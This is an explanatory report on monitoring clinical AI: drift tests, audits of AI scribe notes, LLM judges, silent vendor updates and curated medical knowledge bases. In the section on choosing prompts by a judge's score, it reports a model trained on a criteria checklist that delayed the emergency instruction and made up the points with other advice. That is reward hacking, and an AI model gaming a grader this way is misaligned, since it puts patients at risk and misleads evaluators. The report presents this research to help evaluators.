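A hospital can search for the patient group with the largest decline in performance instead of choosing groups in advance. Dolin and colleagues propose setting a minimum group size for this search. They also suggest testing whether correct and incorrect predictions are distributed differently among patients than before, which can reveal a failure confined to some patients even when average accuracy is stable. A search through hundreds of groups will find one where performance seems to have declined, so the hospital should confirm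 the result on new cases before it acts.

Tests on inputs may not protect all groups equally either. In the Ontario study, the most sensitive method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Watching many measures at once

A hospital that tested ten measures for each of 20 models every month would run 200 monthly tests. At the 5% significance level, it should expect about ten false alarms each month even if no model's performance had changed. Staff would soon stop investigating alarms. Kore and colleagues did not correct their results for multiple comparisons, so some of the individual alarms in their charts may be due to chance.

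The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% for each of the 200. This makes the tests much less able to detect a change. In the image reader's quarterly comparison of 600 cases with another 600, the smallest significant drop in sensitivity, without any margin, rises from 3 percentage points to nearly 7.

A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. A hospital might accept that one alarm in ten will be false. Dolin and colleagues recommend such methods, including SAFFRON, which can handle tests as they arrive. The hospital still has to decide which measures deserve the most protection. It could reasonably give missed cases in a high-risk tool their own limit, outside any correction, and apply the correction to the long list of inputs.

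Repeating one test also raises the risk of a false alarm. A monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the months are independent. "Anytime-valid" tests keep the total risk below a set level however often staff check the results, but they can be slow to detect a real change. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents one for banks that checks whether a credit model still identifies the riskier loans when the overall default rate changes. On past data, the test raised no alarm in 144 months for a model kept up to date, and it flagged a model frozen in 2003 by March 2005. It failed to flag another frozen model in the data held back for the final check. In one simulated failure, its median detection delay was 45 months, compared with 16 for a CUSUM chart.

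### Should formal tests be standard?

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should use formal tests to detect changes in performance, because they now rely on occasional manual checks with no known error rate. A formal test has a false alarm rate set in advance, and another team can repeat it. The alternatives also have weaknesses. Continual learning, for example, updates the model as new cases arrive instead of testing it, but it also needs labels and leaves auditors without a fixed version to examine.

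The case for specific monitoring methods rests more on argument than on results from hospitals. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 sources describing such methods. A third were simulations and another third were opinion papers or narrative reviews. Only nine reported testing or using the methods in a clinic, and few gave reasons for choosing one method over another.

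The guarantees also depend on assumptions that hospital data often violate. The standard tests treat cases within each period as independent, but Bern's 223,840 records came from only 212 patients. Treating each record as a separate case would make tiny differences appear highly significant. Noori and colleagues avoided this by resampling whole patients, which a hospital without a statistician might not think to do.

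Scarce labels are the more serious objection. In the Ontario experiments, a test with 500 images per sample never detected an increase in male patients, and a test with 4,000 detected one only when the increase reached 40%. A small hospital could take months to collect that many X-rays, and these tests did not even need labels. A department that labels ten positive cases a month will usually need several months to detect that the image reader's miss rate has doubled.

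Informal review does not solve this problem, because reviewers have the same ten cases to work with. A clinician may recognise a serious fault from a single case, such as a scan that the tool processed upside down, and the hospital should act on that without waiting for a chart. But for a gradual rise in ordinary misses, the department can at least calculate how long it could remain unaware. If eight months is too long, it can label more cases, pool results with other hospitals or stop using the tool.

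*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for routine drift monitoring, but this limits some tests more than others. Comparing thousands of images before and after launch requires a data scientist. A CUSUM chart of missed cases needs one spreadsheet row per case, once someone has helped to set the limit. Most of the work is in obtaining labels, which the department needs for any audit.

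A sensible minimum for a high-risk tool would be one formal chart tracking its most dangerous error, with a limit based on the number of cases the department can label. Tests on inputs can come second, as a prompt to look more closely. Requiring the full set of tests for every model would take staff time that most hospitals could better use to check more cases.

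## Auditing AI that writes clinical text

To chart missed cases, an auditor must be able to tell clearly whether each case was missed. An AI scribe's notes are harder to score, because two doctors can write different notes about the same consultation and both can be good. The auditor has no single correct note to compare with the draft, so they have to check each statement in it against the recording or transcript.

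A clinical note does not show what an AI scribe left out of it. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) describe a scribe that omits a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The rest of the note may be accurate and well written, so a reader who was not in the room has no reason to suspect a gap. Even a careful audit can suddenly go out of date, because the vendor can change the underlying language model without notice.

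### Sorting errors by type and harm

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes for four types of error taken from earlier research. In the table, the example of misplaced text is hypothetical and the others come from their audit.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note lacks something that was said | The patient answered a question about allergies; the note records a prescription but no allergy status |
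| Addition | The note contains something the consultation does not support | A note of a telephone call describes a physical examination |
| Wrong output | The note changes what was said | "Up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day" becomes 500 mg four times a day |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The information does not belong, or is under the wrong heading | A drug allergy appears only under family history |

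They graded harm separately, because an omission can be trivial or dangerous:

- Critical: the error would plausibly change treatment or safety.
- Supporting: it makes the record worse but does not change what happens next.
- Peripheral: it has no plausible consequence.

Auditors can also rate how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes this way. They found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes and an error that risked serious harm in 5.3%. These physicians had volunteered to try the AI scribe early, so they may not be typical users.

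### The census of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues published their audit in August 2026 and call it a census, because they searched every note. It had five steps.

1. They assembled 142 consultations: 57 recorded UK primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 they had written themselves.
2. The three scribes wrote 565 notes. Scribes B and C listened to audio and wrote one note per consultation, while Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two.
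3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, eleven times for one known kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.
4. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate, using the full note and transcript. A third model decided when they disagreed. In the end, 618 candidates survived.
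5. Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates had survived. A physician who was one of the authors upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31%) contained at least one surviving error. The 618 errors include repeats because several searches could find the same one. Fox and colleagues estimate that about 265 were distinct. Of the 618, 34% were wrong output, 29% were additions, 23% were omissions and 7% were misplaced text. The rest did not fit the scheme.

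The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Staff relying on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another consultation, a doctor suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the splint had been applied.

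The clinicians' checks are weaker evidence than they seem. The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw as genuine errors, including all 13 candidates that the models had refuted. Either the models were too strict or clinicians tend to accept any error they are shown, and it isn't possible to tell which from these checks.

The scribes also had no patient records, which in real use might have supplied names, sex and dates. The share of notes with an error falls to 25% when errors involving invented identities or dates are excluded. The census did not include notes written by doctors, so it cannot show whether scribes make more errors than doctors do. Its authors work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, although they used none of its products in the census.

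### Why the error rate ranged from 28% to 97%

Fox and colleagues then reviewed a fifth of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, under a more lenient standard. Under the strict instruction used in the census, the model had to refute a candidate if it reasonably could or if it was uncertain. Under the new instruction, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the error was minor.

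| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

In the first and last rows, the same model read the same notes and transcripts, and only the instruction differed. The share of notes with an error rose so high because there were about 11 candidate errors per note, and a reviewer who accepts most candidates will confirm at least one in almost every note.

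The lenient reviewer confirmed all 134 errors that the strict panel had confirmed, and 889 more. The two standards therefore differ mainly in which problems are worth reporting. For example, the strict panel confirmed 4% of the suspected cases of misplaced text, and the lenient reviewer confirmed 89%. Neither 28% nor 97% is the true error rate, because there is no agreed definition of an error.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits but 23% in the census. The strict panel confirmed only 6% of candidate omissions but 25% of candidate fabrications, partly because it counted a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues counted the share of notes with an omission, they found 15%, close to the 18% in the physicians' pilot.

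A hospital should choose its standard for what counts as an error before it sees the results, and use the same standard for every vendor and audit. A strict standard suits a count of errors that could change treatment, while a lenient one suits a list of problems for the vendor to fix. If a vendor quotes an error rate, the hospital should ask for the exact instructions the reviewers received.

### Setting up an LLM judge

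Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. Clinicians cannot check every note, so vendors and hospitals increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output against written criteria. The census used LLM judges to review candidate errors.

Setting up an LLM judge begins with the criteria. If they don't mention follow-up instructions, the judge may pass a note that lacks a warning about chest pain, even if it applies the other criteria well. Terms such as "critical" also need written definitions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues found that without definitions, two language models grading how much the same details mattered agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). With definitions, a different pair of models reached 0.66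 on a larger set of details.

The team then locks the judge by fixing everything that could alter its verdicts: the model version, prompts, criteria, any example answers, input preparation, settings, and the rule for combining scores. The jump from 9.3% to 79.0% shows how much a single unlocked instruction could matter. Updating the judge's model creates a new judge, even if the product name stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 as four separate judges. It measures each judge's accuracy, whether its verdict changes when two answers swap places, and whether it favours longer answers.

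Next, several clinicians apply the same criteria to the same notes, without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. The team decides in advance how to resolve disagreements and how well the judge must perform. If a criterion has a right answer, such as whether the note kept the emergency instruction, the team can settle disagreements with a final label. Clinicians may reasonably differ on other criteria, such as whether a note is complete enough. For these, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting where the judge falls within the range of clinicians' opinions.

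Many teams skip this comparison. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, and 13 of those studies had no validation by human experts.

### How 90% agreement can hide every unsafe note

Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example in which clinicians and a judge check 100 notes for an emergency-care instruction. The clinicians' labels serve as the reference.

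| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 0 | 5 |
| Judge: safe | 5 | 90 |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 90 of the 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones, so its sensitivity is zero.

If 50 of the notes had been unsafe, the same five misses and five false alarms would have given 90% agreement and 90% sensitivity. Kappa would have been 0.80, compared with −0.05 in the first case. A report on a judge should therefore include the full table for each criterion. The test also needs enough unsafe notes to measure sensitivity, which may mean adding high-risk cases and reporting them separately.

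Real judges can fail in a similar way. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, judges that had to give a pass or fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of several judges agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did. A group of models offers little protection when its members make the same mistakes, although the earlier study of head-scan reports favoured groups.

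### Why judges miss omissions

To test whether judges notice missing facts, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing a single error. They used 495 pairs in the main test, 293 with a fact removed from the copy and 202 with a fact added or altered.

The researchers tried eight judge designs. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered once or eight times. The researchers measured how often each design rated the flawed note below the clean version, counting ties as half, so chance would score 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

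Omissions are harder to detect in a hospital, which has no complete version of the same note for comparison. When each note was judged on its own, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is probably because the judge can search the transcript for a drug that was added to the note, but when a drug is missing, the note contains nothing to search for. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and using software to improve the prompt changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did not make them much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

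Using a checklist to search for gaps worked better. A language model first lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. It then checks whether each fact appears in the note, and flags the note if a critical one is missing. Fox and colleagues also tested a single long prompt that told the model to follow a similar procedure and let it reason at greater length.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer receives |
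|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fact checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

The rule for flagging a note matters as much as the list of facts used to check it. A typical list had about 38 facts, so a note missing one critical fact would still have an average score of 97%. In a smaller test, flagging notes by their average score caught 7.6% of the notes that had an omission, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms.

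Both methods still miss most omissions. They almost always fail when the omitted fact also appears elsewhere in the note. The separate checks caught none of 57 such cases, and the long prompt caught four. Their thresholds also failed on real scribe notes from the census, where the two methods flagged 22% and 44% of the notes with no confirmed error. After the researchers reset the threshold for the long prompt, it found 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5% of the others. A hospital would also have to set the threshold using its own notes. The separate fact checks are also poor at finding invented content, so they need to be used with a second judge.

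Human reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, but did about as well on omissions as on false statements. A hospital can reasonably use an ordinary AI judge to look for added or altered facts, but it still needs clinicians to check for omissions by comparing a sample of notes with the transcripts.

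### Choosing prompts by a judge's score

Teams also use judges to choose between versions of a scribe. Suppose a scribe omits emergency instructions from 8% of its notes with prompt A and from 2% with prompt B. The judge's criteria do not cover these instructions, and it scores A at 8.9 and B at 8.7 because A's notes are tidier. A team that goes by the score will keep the more dangerous prompt. If it chooses this way every month, the score can keep rising while the omission persists or spreads. Training the scribe on the judge's scores carries the same risk.

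Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a model trained on the total score from a list of criteria. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the points by adding other advice. On physicians' criteria kept out of training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. In another study, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Neither result comes from patient care, so the size of the danger there is unknown.

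The remedy is a test that does not depend on the judge. Clinicians compare the new version with the one it would replace, using sealed cases that nobody used to develop or select the new version. They should not have helped build the judge or choose the new version, and they should not know which version wrote each note or how the judge scored it. The team sets the pass mark beforehand and looks separately at serious harms and at results for different groups of patients.

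Once the results of a sealed test guide a revision, the test's cases are no longer independent, and the next decision needs new ones, which is expensive. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored launch for a narrow, low-risk change, but they want a test in real clinical work for a broad, high-risk change that would be hard to reverse.

### Monitoring by capability

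Many hospitals use one language model for several jobs. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks that use the same model and the same ability. Scribe notes, summaries of hospital stays and discharge instructions would all count as summarisation. Other groups include translation, extracting data from records and answering clinical questions.

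They give two reasons not to monitor each task separately. First, a sepsis model learns one task from a particular population, so its developers should expect it to get worse as that population changes. A general language model did not learn any particular clinical task this way, so the hospital cannot assume it will decline in the same way. Second, separate monitoring becomes impractical as the number of uses grows, and it can miss a weakness that several tasks share.

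Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital where all three kinds of summary occasionally omit information. Staff have to combine the results to see that the omissions occur with very long inputs. Shortening the inputs then fixes the problem in all three.

Some hypothetical numbers show when combining helps. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs from each task, and 2% normally lack important information.

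| Task | Expected errors | Fault in all three tasks | Fault in scribe notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Scribe notes | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Discharge instructions | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 21 | 17 |

If nothing had changed, a single task would still produce seven or more errors about 11% of the time, so seven errors in each of the three tasks would cause little concern if each task were checked alone. But a total of 21 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. A fault that affects only the scribe is easier to detect in the scribe's notes than in the total. Nine or more errors in those notes would occur by chance about 2% of the time, while a total of 17 or more would occur about 10% of the time. A hospital should therefore check both the combined results and each task.

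Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations without human review, still need their own monitoring. They also note that the list of capabilities is incomplete, that one fix may not suit every task, and that staff may build private tools that the hospital never counts. Their plan relies on automatic checks, including LLM judges, with people reviewing the flagged cases. The fault in their example is missing information, which LLM judges are particularly bad at detecting, so the plan would also need to include a random sample of unflagged outputs. They report no results from a hospital that has used their proposed method.

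### Unannounced vendor updates

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider does not disclose. The change may be to the language model itself, its hidden instructions, safety filters, document search, or the rules for choosing which model answers a request.

Researchers examined nine companies that sell access to their own language models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented a way to request a fixed version. Two published a list showing which version each general product name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in use was the one covered by the company's published safety tests. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

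A scribe vendor may buy its language model from one of these companies, which adds another place where a change can go unreported. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three scribes in the census, so they could identify the products only by the dates they collected the notes.

An update can improve a model's average accuracy and still cause new errors. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites evidence of this and reports that providers rarely disclose which cases have become worse. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a vendor's claim of better accuracy that its AI scribe still handles the most dangerous cases correctly.

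NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the UK medicines regulator, tells hospital boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including when the vendor updates its AI model. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds that hospitals should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

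### What to do after an update

The hospital first reruns a fixed set of regression cases, which are stored consultations used to check whether old failures have returned. The set should include past errors and known hazards, such as a telephone call, an inaudible answer about allergies, a treatment that the doctor withdraws, and a very long consultation. Recordings with actors avoid privacy problems, and the UK ones in the census are publicly available. Because some updates are unannounced, the hospital should also run the set on a schedule, perhaps weekly.

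Reviewers then compare the old and new results case by case. *RADE* (2026), a framework for the safe use of language models, offers a simple measure:

D = share of cases in which the new version's outcome differs from the old version's

*RADE* calculates D, the share of cases whose result changes between versions, from outcomes such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. A hospital could use pass and fail grades instead. Suppose the old scribe failed 10 of 200 cases and the new one fails 8. If the new one passes 7 cases that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one passed, D is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. Although there are fewer failures overall, someone should read the five new ones before the hospital accepts the update. As with any stored test of a language model, the hospital should run each case several times.

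D misses any change that leaves the grade the same. If the AI used to omit a patient's allergy and now invents one, its note fails both times. Reviewers should therefore record the type and severity of each error as well as the grade.

The judge must not change during this comparison. To check this, the hospital should have it grade a stored set of notes that clinicians have already labelled. If its grades for those notes have changed, the judge has changed, and its scores for the new scribe can't be compared with the earlier scores.

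Fixed cases cannot show how the new version handles current patients, so clinicians then review fresh notes. *Beyond Time Saved*, a guide to evaluating AI documentation, suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before they read the AI draft. Writing first makes omissions easier to notice. The guide also recommends extra checks of complex or sensitive consultations, such as when a doctor discloses a serious diagnosis. The hospital should report the results of these checks separately from the random sample.

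If clinicians review a random sample of 60 fresh notes and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 5%, similar to the rate in the physicians' pilot. The sample should include notes that the judge passed, and the clinicians should not see its verdicts. The hospital can use a CUSUM chart to track the clinicians' disagreements with the judge. If the clinicians find more missing instructions while the judge's scores stay level, the hospital should act on the clinicians' findings.

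## Building and maintaining a professional knowledge base

Reviewers can check an AI scribe's note against the recording of the consultation, but they have to check a model's answer to a clinical question, such as whether two drugs are safe together, against current professional knowledge. Much of that knowledge is in curated knowledge bases, which are collections of entries that experts select, review, date and revise. Clinicians used these long before language models existed. Hospitals now also connect language models to them, so a wrong or outdated entry can reach a clinician either directly or through a model.

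### Choosing the questions and the sources

Editors first decide which questions the knowledge base will answer. UpToDate, a widely used clinical reference, frames each question around a patient population, an intervention, a comparator and the outcomes that matter to patients (PICO), according to its *Editorial Policy*. In 2020, for example, editors might have asked whether the steroid dexamethasone, compared with usual care, reduces deaths within 28 days in adults hospitalized with COVID-19.

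A precise question makes the search repeatable. *A practical assessment protocol for clinically relevant P-glycoprotein-mediated drug-drug interactions* (Bogaard, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a Dutch team would assess these interactions. P-glycoprotein pumps drugs out of the body's tissues, for example back into the gut, so a drug that blocks it can raise the blood level of another drug, sometimes to a toxic one. The protocol gives the exact search terms for two literature databases and the kinds of study that count. The team gives priority to human studies and uses laboratory studies mainly to explain limited or conflicting human results. It leaves out animal studies because they translate poorly to patients. Two pharmacists independently assess the evidence before a panel discusses it.

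UpToDate covers more than 25 specialties and uses a quicker method. According to UpToDate, its editors continuously review over 450 journals, rely on good, current systematic reviews where they exist, and otherwise summarise the key studies. This makes broad coverage possible, but an entry can repeat faults in the reviews it relies on.

### Grading the evidence with GRADE

Most clinical references rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) or a similar system. GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation.

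Certainty starts from the study design. Randomised trials begin as high-certainty evidence, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*, and other studies usually begin as low. Reviewers then look for five problems, each of which can lower the rating by one or two levels:

- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the study in a way that could distort the result.
- Inconsistency: similar studies reached different results.
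- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: there were too few patients or events to pin down the effect.
- Publication bias: researchers probably left unfavourable studies unpublished.

The rating of evidence from non-randomised studies can also go up. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children, lists the reasons: a large effect, a larger effect at higher doses, or remaining confounding that probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. The final rating for each outcome is high, moderate, low or very low.

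The dexamethasone question shows how this works. In 2020 the RECOVERY trial randomly assigned patients in UK hospitals to dexamethasone or usual care.

| Support at the start of the trial | Deaths within 28 days, dexamethasone | Deaths within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| No oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The evidence starts at high certainty. Doctors knew which patients received dexamethasone, but this is unlikely to have biased a count of deaths. Among patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about one death for every eight treated. Among patients who did not need oxygen, the result was compatible with a small benefit or with substantial harm, so reviewers would lower the certainty for this group for imprecision.

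The rating also depends on the exact claim, which *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls the target of the certainty rating. For patients on oxygen alone, the trial's 95% confidence interval corresponds to roughly 2 to 7 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Reviewers can be fairly sure that the drug prevents some deaths in this group, but not that it prevents at least 5 per 100.

Under *Core GRADE 7*, a panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. UpToDate grades each recommendation with a number for its strength (1 for strong, 2 for weak) and a letter for the certainty of the evidence (A for high, B for moderate, C for low). An editor might give dexamethasone a 1B for patients on ventilators, because the benefit is large but the estimate comes from one subgroup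 of one trial. For patients who do not need oxygen, the editor might recommend against the drug with a grade of 2C.

Most of UpToDate's recommendations are Grade 2 (weak), and the publisher acknowledges that grading involves subjective judgment. Strong recommendations based on weak evidence, graded 1C, deserve particular attention. *UpToDate adherence to GRADE criteria for strong recommendations* (2017), a survey of more than 9,400 UpToDate recommendations, explains that GRADE discourages such recommendations but recognises five situations that may justify them. A hospital auditing a clinical reference could list the 1C entries in one specialty and check whether each cites one of these situations.

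### Review and conflicts of interest

Someone other than the author then checks the draft. At UpToDate, a staff physician and an outside section editor review every new topic and revision, and anonymous peer reviewers read a selection. OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations run by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, enforces this rule through its software. According to the FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for OncoKB*, the software shows a reviewer every change since the last review and who made it, and staff cannot approve their own changes.

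UpToDate asks contributors once a year about their financial relationships over the previous two years. OncoKB requires at least three confirmations from its committee of senior physicians and scientists before it changes the level of evidence for a mutation. Committee members with a conflict of interest may advise, but they cannot supply any of the three.

These rules show how publishers handle declared interests, but not how much commercial influence remains. UpToDate prints contributors' disclosures on each topic, so outside researchers could investigate this by comparing how often authors with and without ties to a manufacturer strongly recommend its drugs on similar evidence.

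### One recommendation in three forms

An editor can store the dexamethasone recommendation in three ways. The wording below is illustrative.

| Form | Content |
|---|---|
| Prose | For adults in hospital with COVID-19 who are on a ventilator, we recommend dexamethasone, 6 mg once a day for up to 10 days (Grade 1B). The main evidence is the RECOVERY trial. |
| Coded rule | IF the diagnosis is COVID-19 AND the patient is an adult in hospital AND is on a ventilator AND has no order for dexamethasone, THEN suggest dexamethasone 6 mg daily |
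| Linked facts | Dexamethasone → reduces deaths from → COVID-19 in adults on a ventilator; this link → rests on → RECOVERY; dexamethasone → can raise → blood glucose |

Prose can give a clinician the reasons for a recommendation and its exceptions, but ordinary software cannot reliably apply prose to a patient's record. If the recommendation is coded as a rule, the software can use it to trigger a reminder. *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, Clinical Quality Language, and Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine* describes a library of imaging advice whose editors rewrite each recommendation as "If [condition] Then [action]". By December 2018 the library held 765 graded statements from 134 sources.

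The rule works only if it uses the same terms as the record, and standard vocabularies provide shared terms. SNOMED CT has a code for each diagnosis (840539006 for COVID-19), and RxNorm has one for each drug ingredient (3264 for dexamethasone), so the software recognises the drug under any brand name.

A hospital can also use a coded rule to audit its own care. In *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations*, researchers coded a dexamethasone recommendation and connected it to the records of the Charité hospital in Berlin. The software counted the patients to whom the recommendation applied from March 2020 to May 2021 and calculated the share who received dexamethasone. The researchers could then compare changes in prescribing with the release dates of the RECOVERY results.

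Coding a guideline forces decisions that prose can leave open. For example, if a rule recommends steroids for COVID-19 patients who "need oxygen", the programmer must decide whether it includes someone who already used oxygen at home for another lung disease. A wrong guess could lead to steroids being recommended for patients with mild COVID-19. *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts* (Shivers, Amlung and colleagues, 2021) concludes from work on World Health Organization recommendations that coding requires expertise in the field and that the result needs clinical validation before use. Software can help with the checking. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated logic checks found inconsistencies and gaps in guidelines that human reviewers had missed.

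A knowledge graph links facts so that software can follow the connections between them. The software could list every recommendation based on the RECOVERY trial, or find patients with diabetes who are about to receive a drug that raises blood glucose. But a short link can leave out the conditions under which it is true. "Dexamethasone treats COVID-19" would be misleading for patients who do not need oxygen, so each link has to include its population, grade and source.

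The reasons for a recommendation can also be lost when it is transferred between systems. *State-of-the-Art Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)–Based Data Model and Structure Implementations* distinguishes two projects that use FHIR, a common format for exchanging health data. One codes the justification for a recommendation, and the other codes how to carry it out. A hospital that imports only the instructions may not be able to tell a 1A recommendation from a 2C one.

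### How three kinds of knowledge base work

Clinical references, drug-interaction databases and gene-variant databases follow the same basic steps, but their standards differ. The table also includes ClinGen, a US government-funded resource whose expert panels classify inherited gene variants.

| | UpToDate | Dutch interaction protocol | OncoKB | ClinGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | A topic with graded recommendations | A pair of drugs | A mutation in one type of cancer | An inherited variant and a disease |
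| Who decides | Authors and editors | Panel of 11, by consensus | Committee, with at least three confirmations | Expert panel, by majority vote |
| If evidence is lacking | Recommends from expert experience where possible | Extrapolates for high-risk drugs | Assigns no level | Classifies as uncertain, or leaves unclassified |
| Updating | Continuous, without a fixed schedule | Monthly check for new drugs; reassessment when regulators or clinicians report something new | New data within 12 months | Every two years for uncertain and "likely pathogenic" variants |

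The differences in the third row come from different uses. A doctor has to treat the patient even when nobody has run a trial, so expert advice is better than no advice, as long as the entry labels it as expert advice. A gene panel can wait for stronger evidence, and if it wrongly classified a harmless variant as dangerous, healthy relatives might have unnecessary treatment.

The Dutch protocol shows why a measured interaction does not always become an alert. By default, the team ignores an interaction if the body's exposure to the drug stays between 80% and 125% of normal. Quinidine, a heart drug, doubles exposure to the hay fever drug fexofenadine, far above that range. But the raised levels are within those seen in well-controlled trials of fexofenadine, so Bogaard and colleagues propose no alert. They are stricter with high-risk drugs, such as those whose toxic dose is at most twice the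 effective one. For these, a clinically relevant or uncertain effect with one drug that blocks the pump can lead to alerts for other drugs that block it, including untested combinations.

Software then shows the alerts to the people who prescribe and dispense drugs. The Dutch recommendations go into Pharmabase, a national drug database that about 65% of community pharmacies and 45% of general practices use.

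### What the FDA examined

Companies seeking approval for a genetic test have to show that the variants it detects are linked to disease. Since 2018 they have been able to cite databases that the FDA recognises. The scheme is voluntary, and the FDA lists only two databases, ClinGen (recognised in 2018) and OncoKB (2021).

The FDA examined OncoKB's written procedures, staff qualifications, handling of conflicts of interest, security and version control. It also examined the training for curators, who take a test with a recommended pass mark of 80% and then complete a trial assignment that a senior scientist reviews. Finally, it reviewed a validation exercise on assigning the FDA's levels of evidence, in which consistency ranged from 85.7% to 100%.

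The FDA's recognition of OncoKB covers one tab of its website, which lists mutations with their FDA level of evidence. It does not cover OncoKB's information on treatments, and users who leave the tab have to click through a warning. An AI tool that retrieves text from the rest of the site therefore cannot claim FDA recognition for that text.

The FDA reviewed ClinGen's overall procedures and the work of three panels, then judged that its conclusions applied to the other panels. The FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data* describes how at least two reviewers evaluate each variant before a panel approves the classification. Reviewing procedures and a sample of the work is practical because no regulator could recheck every entry. Such a review is good evidence that a database's methods are sound, but weaker evidence that any particular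 entry is right.

### Versions and the delay before an update

Each entry needs a date and version number so that a hospital can later establish what a clinician or model could have read on a given day. OncoKB releases its data monthly, lists the changes and keeps earlier versions available. When editors retire an entry, they should remove it from searches but keep it in an archive with the date and reason. Without the archive, an auditor may be unable to explain an answer that was correct when the model gave it.

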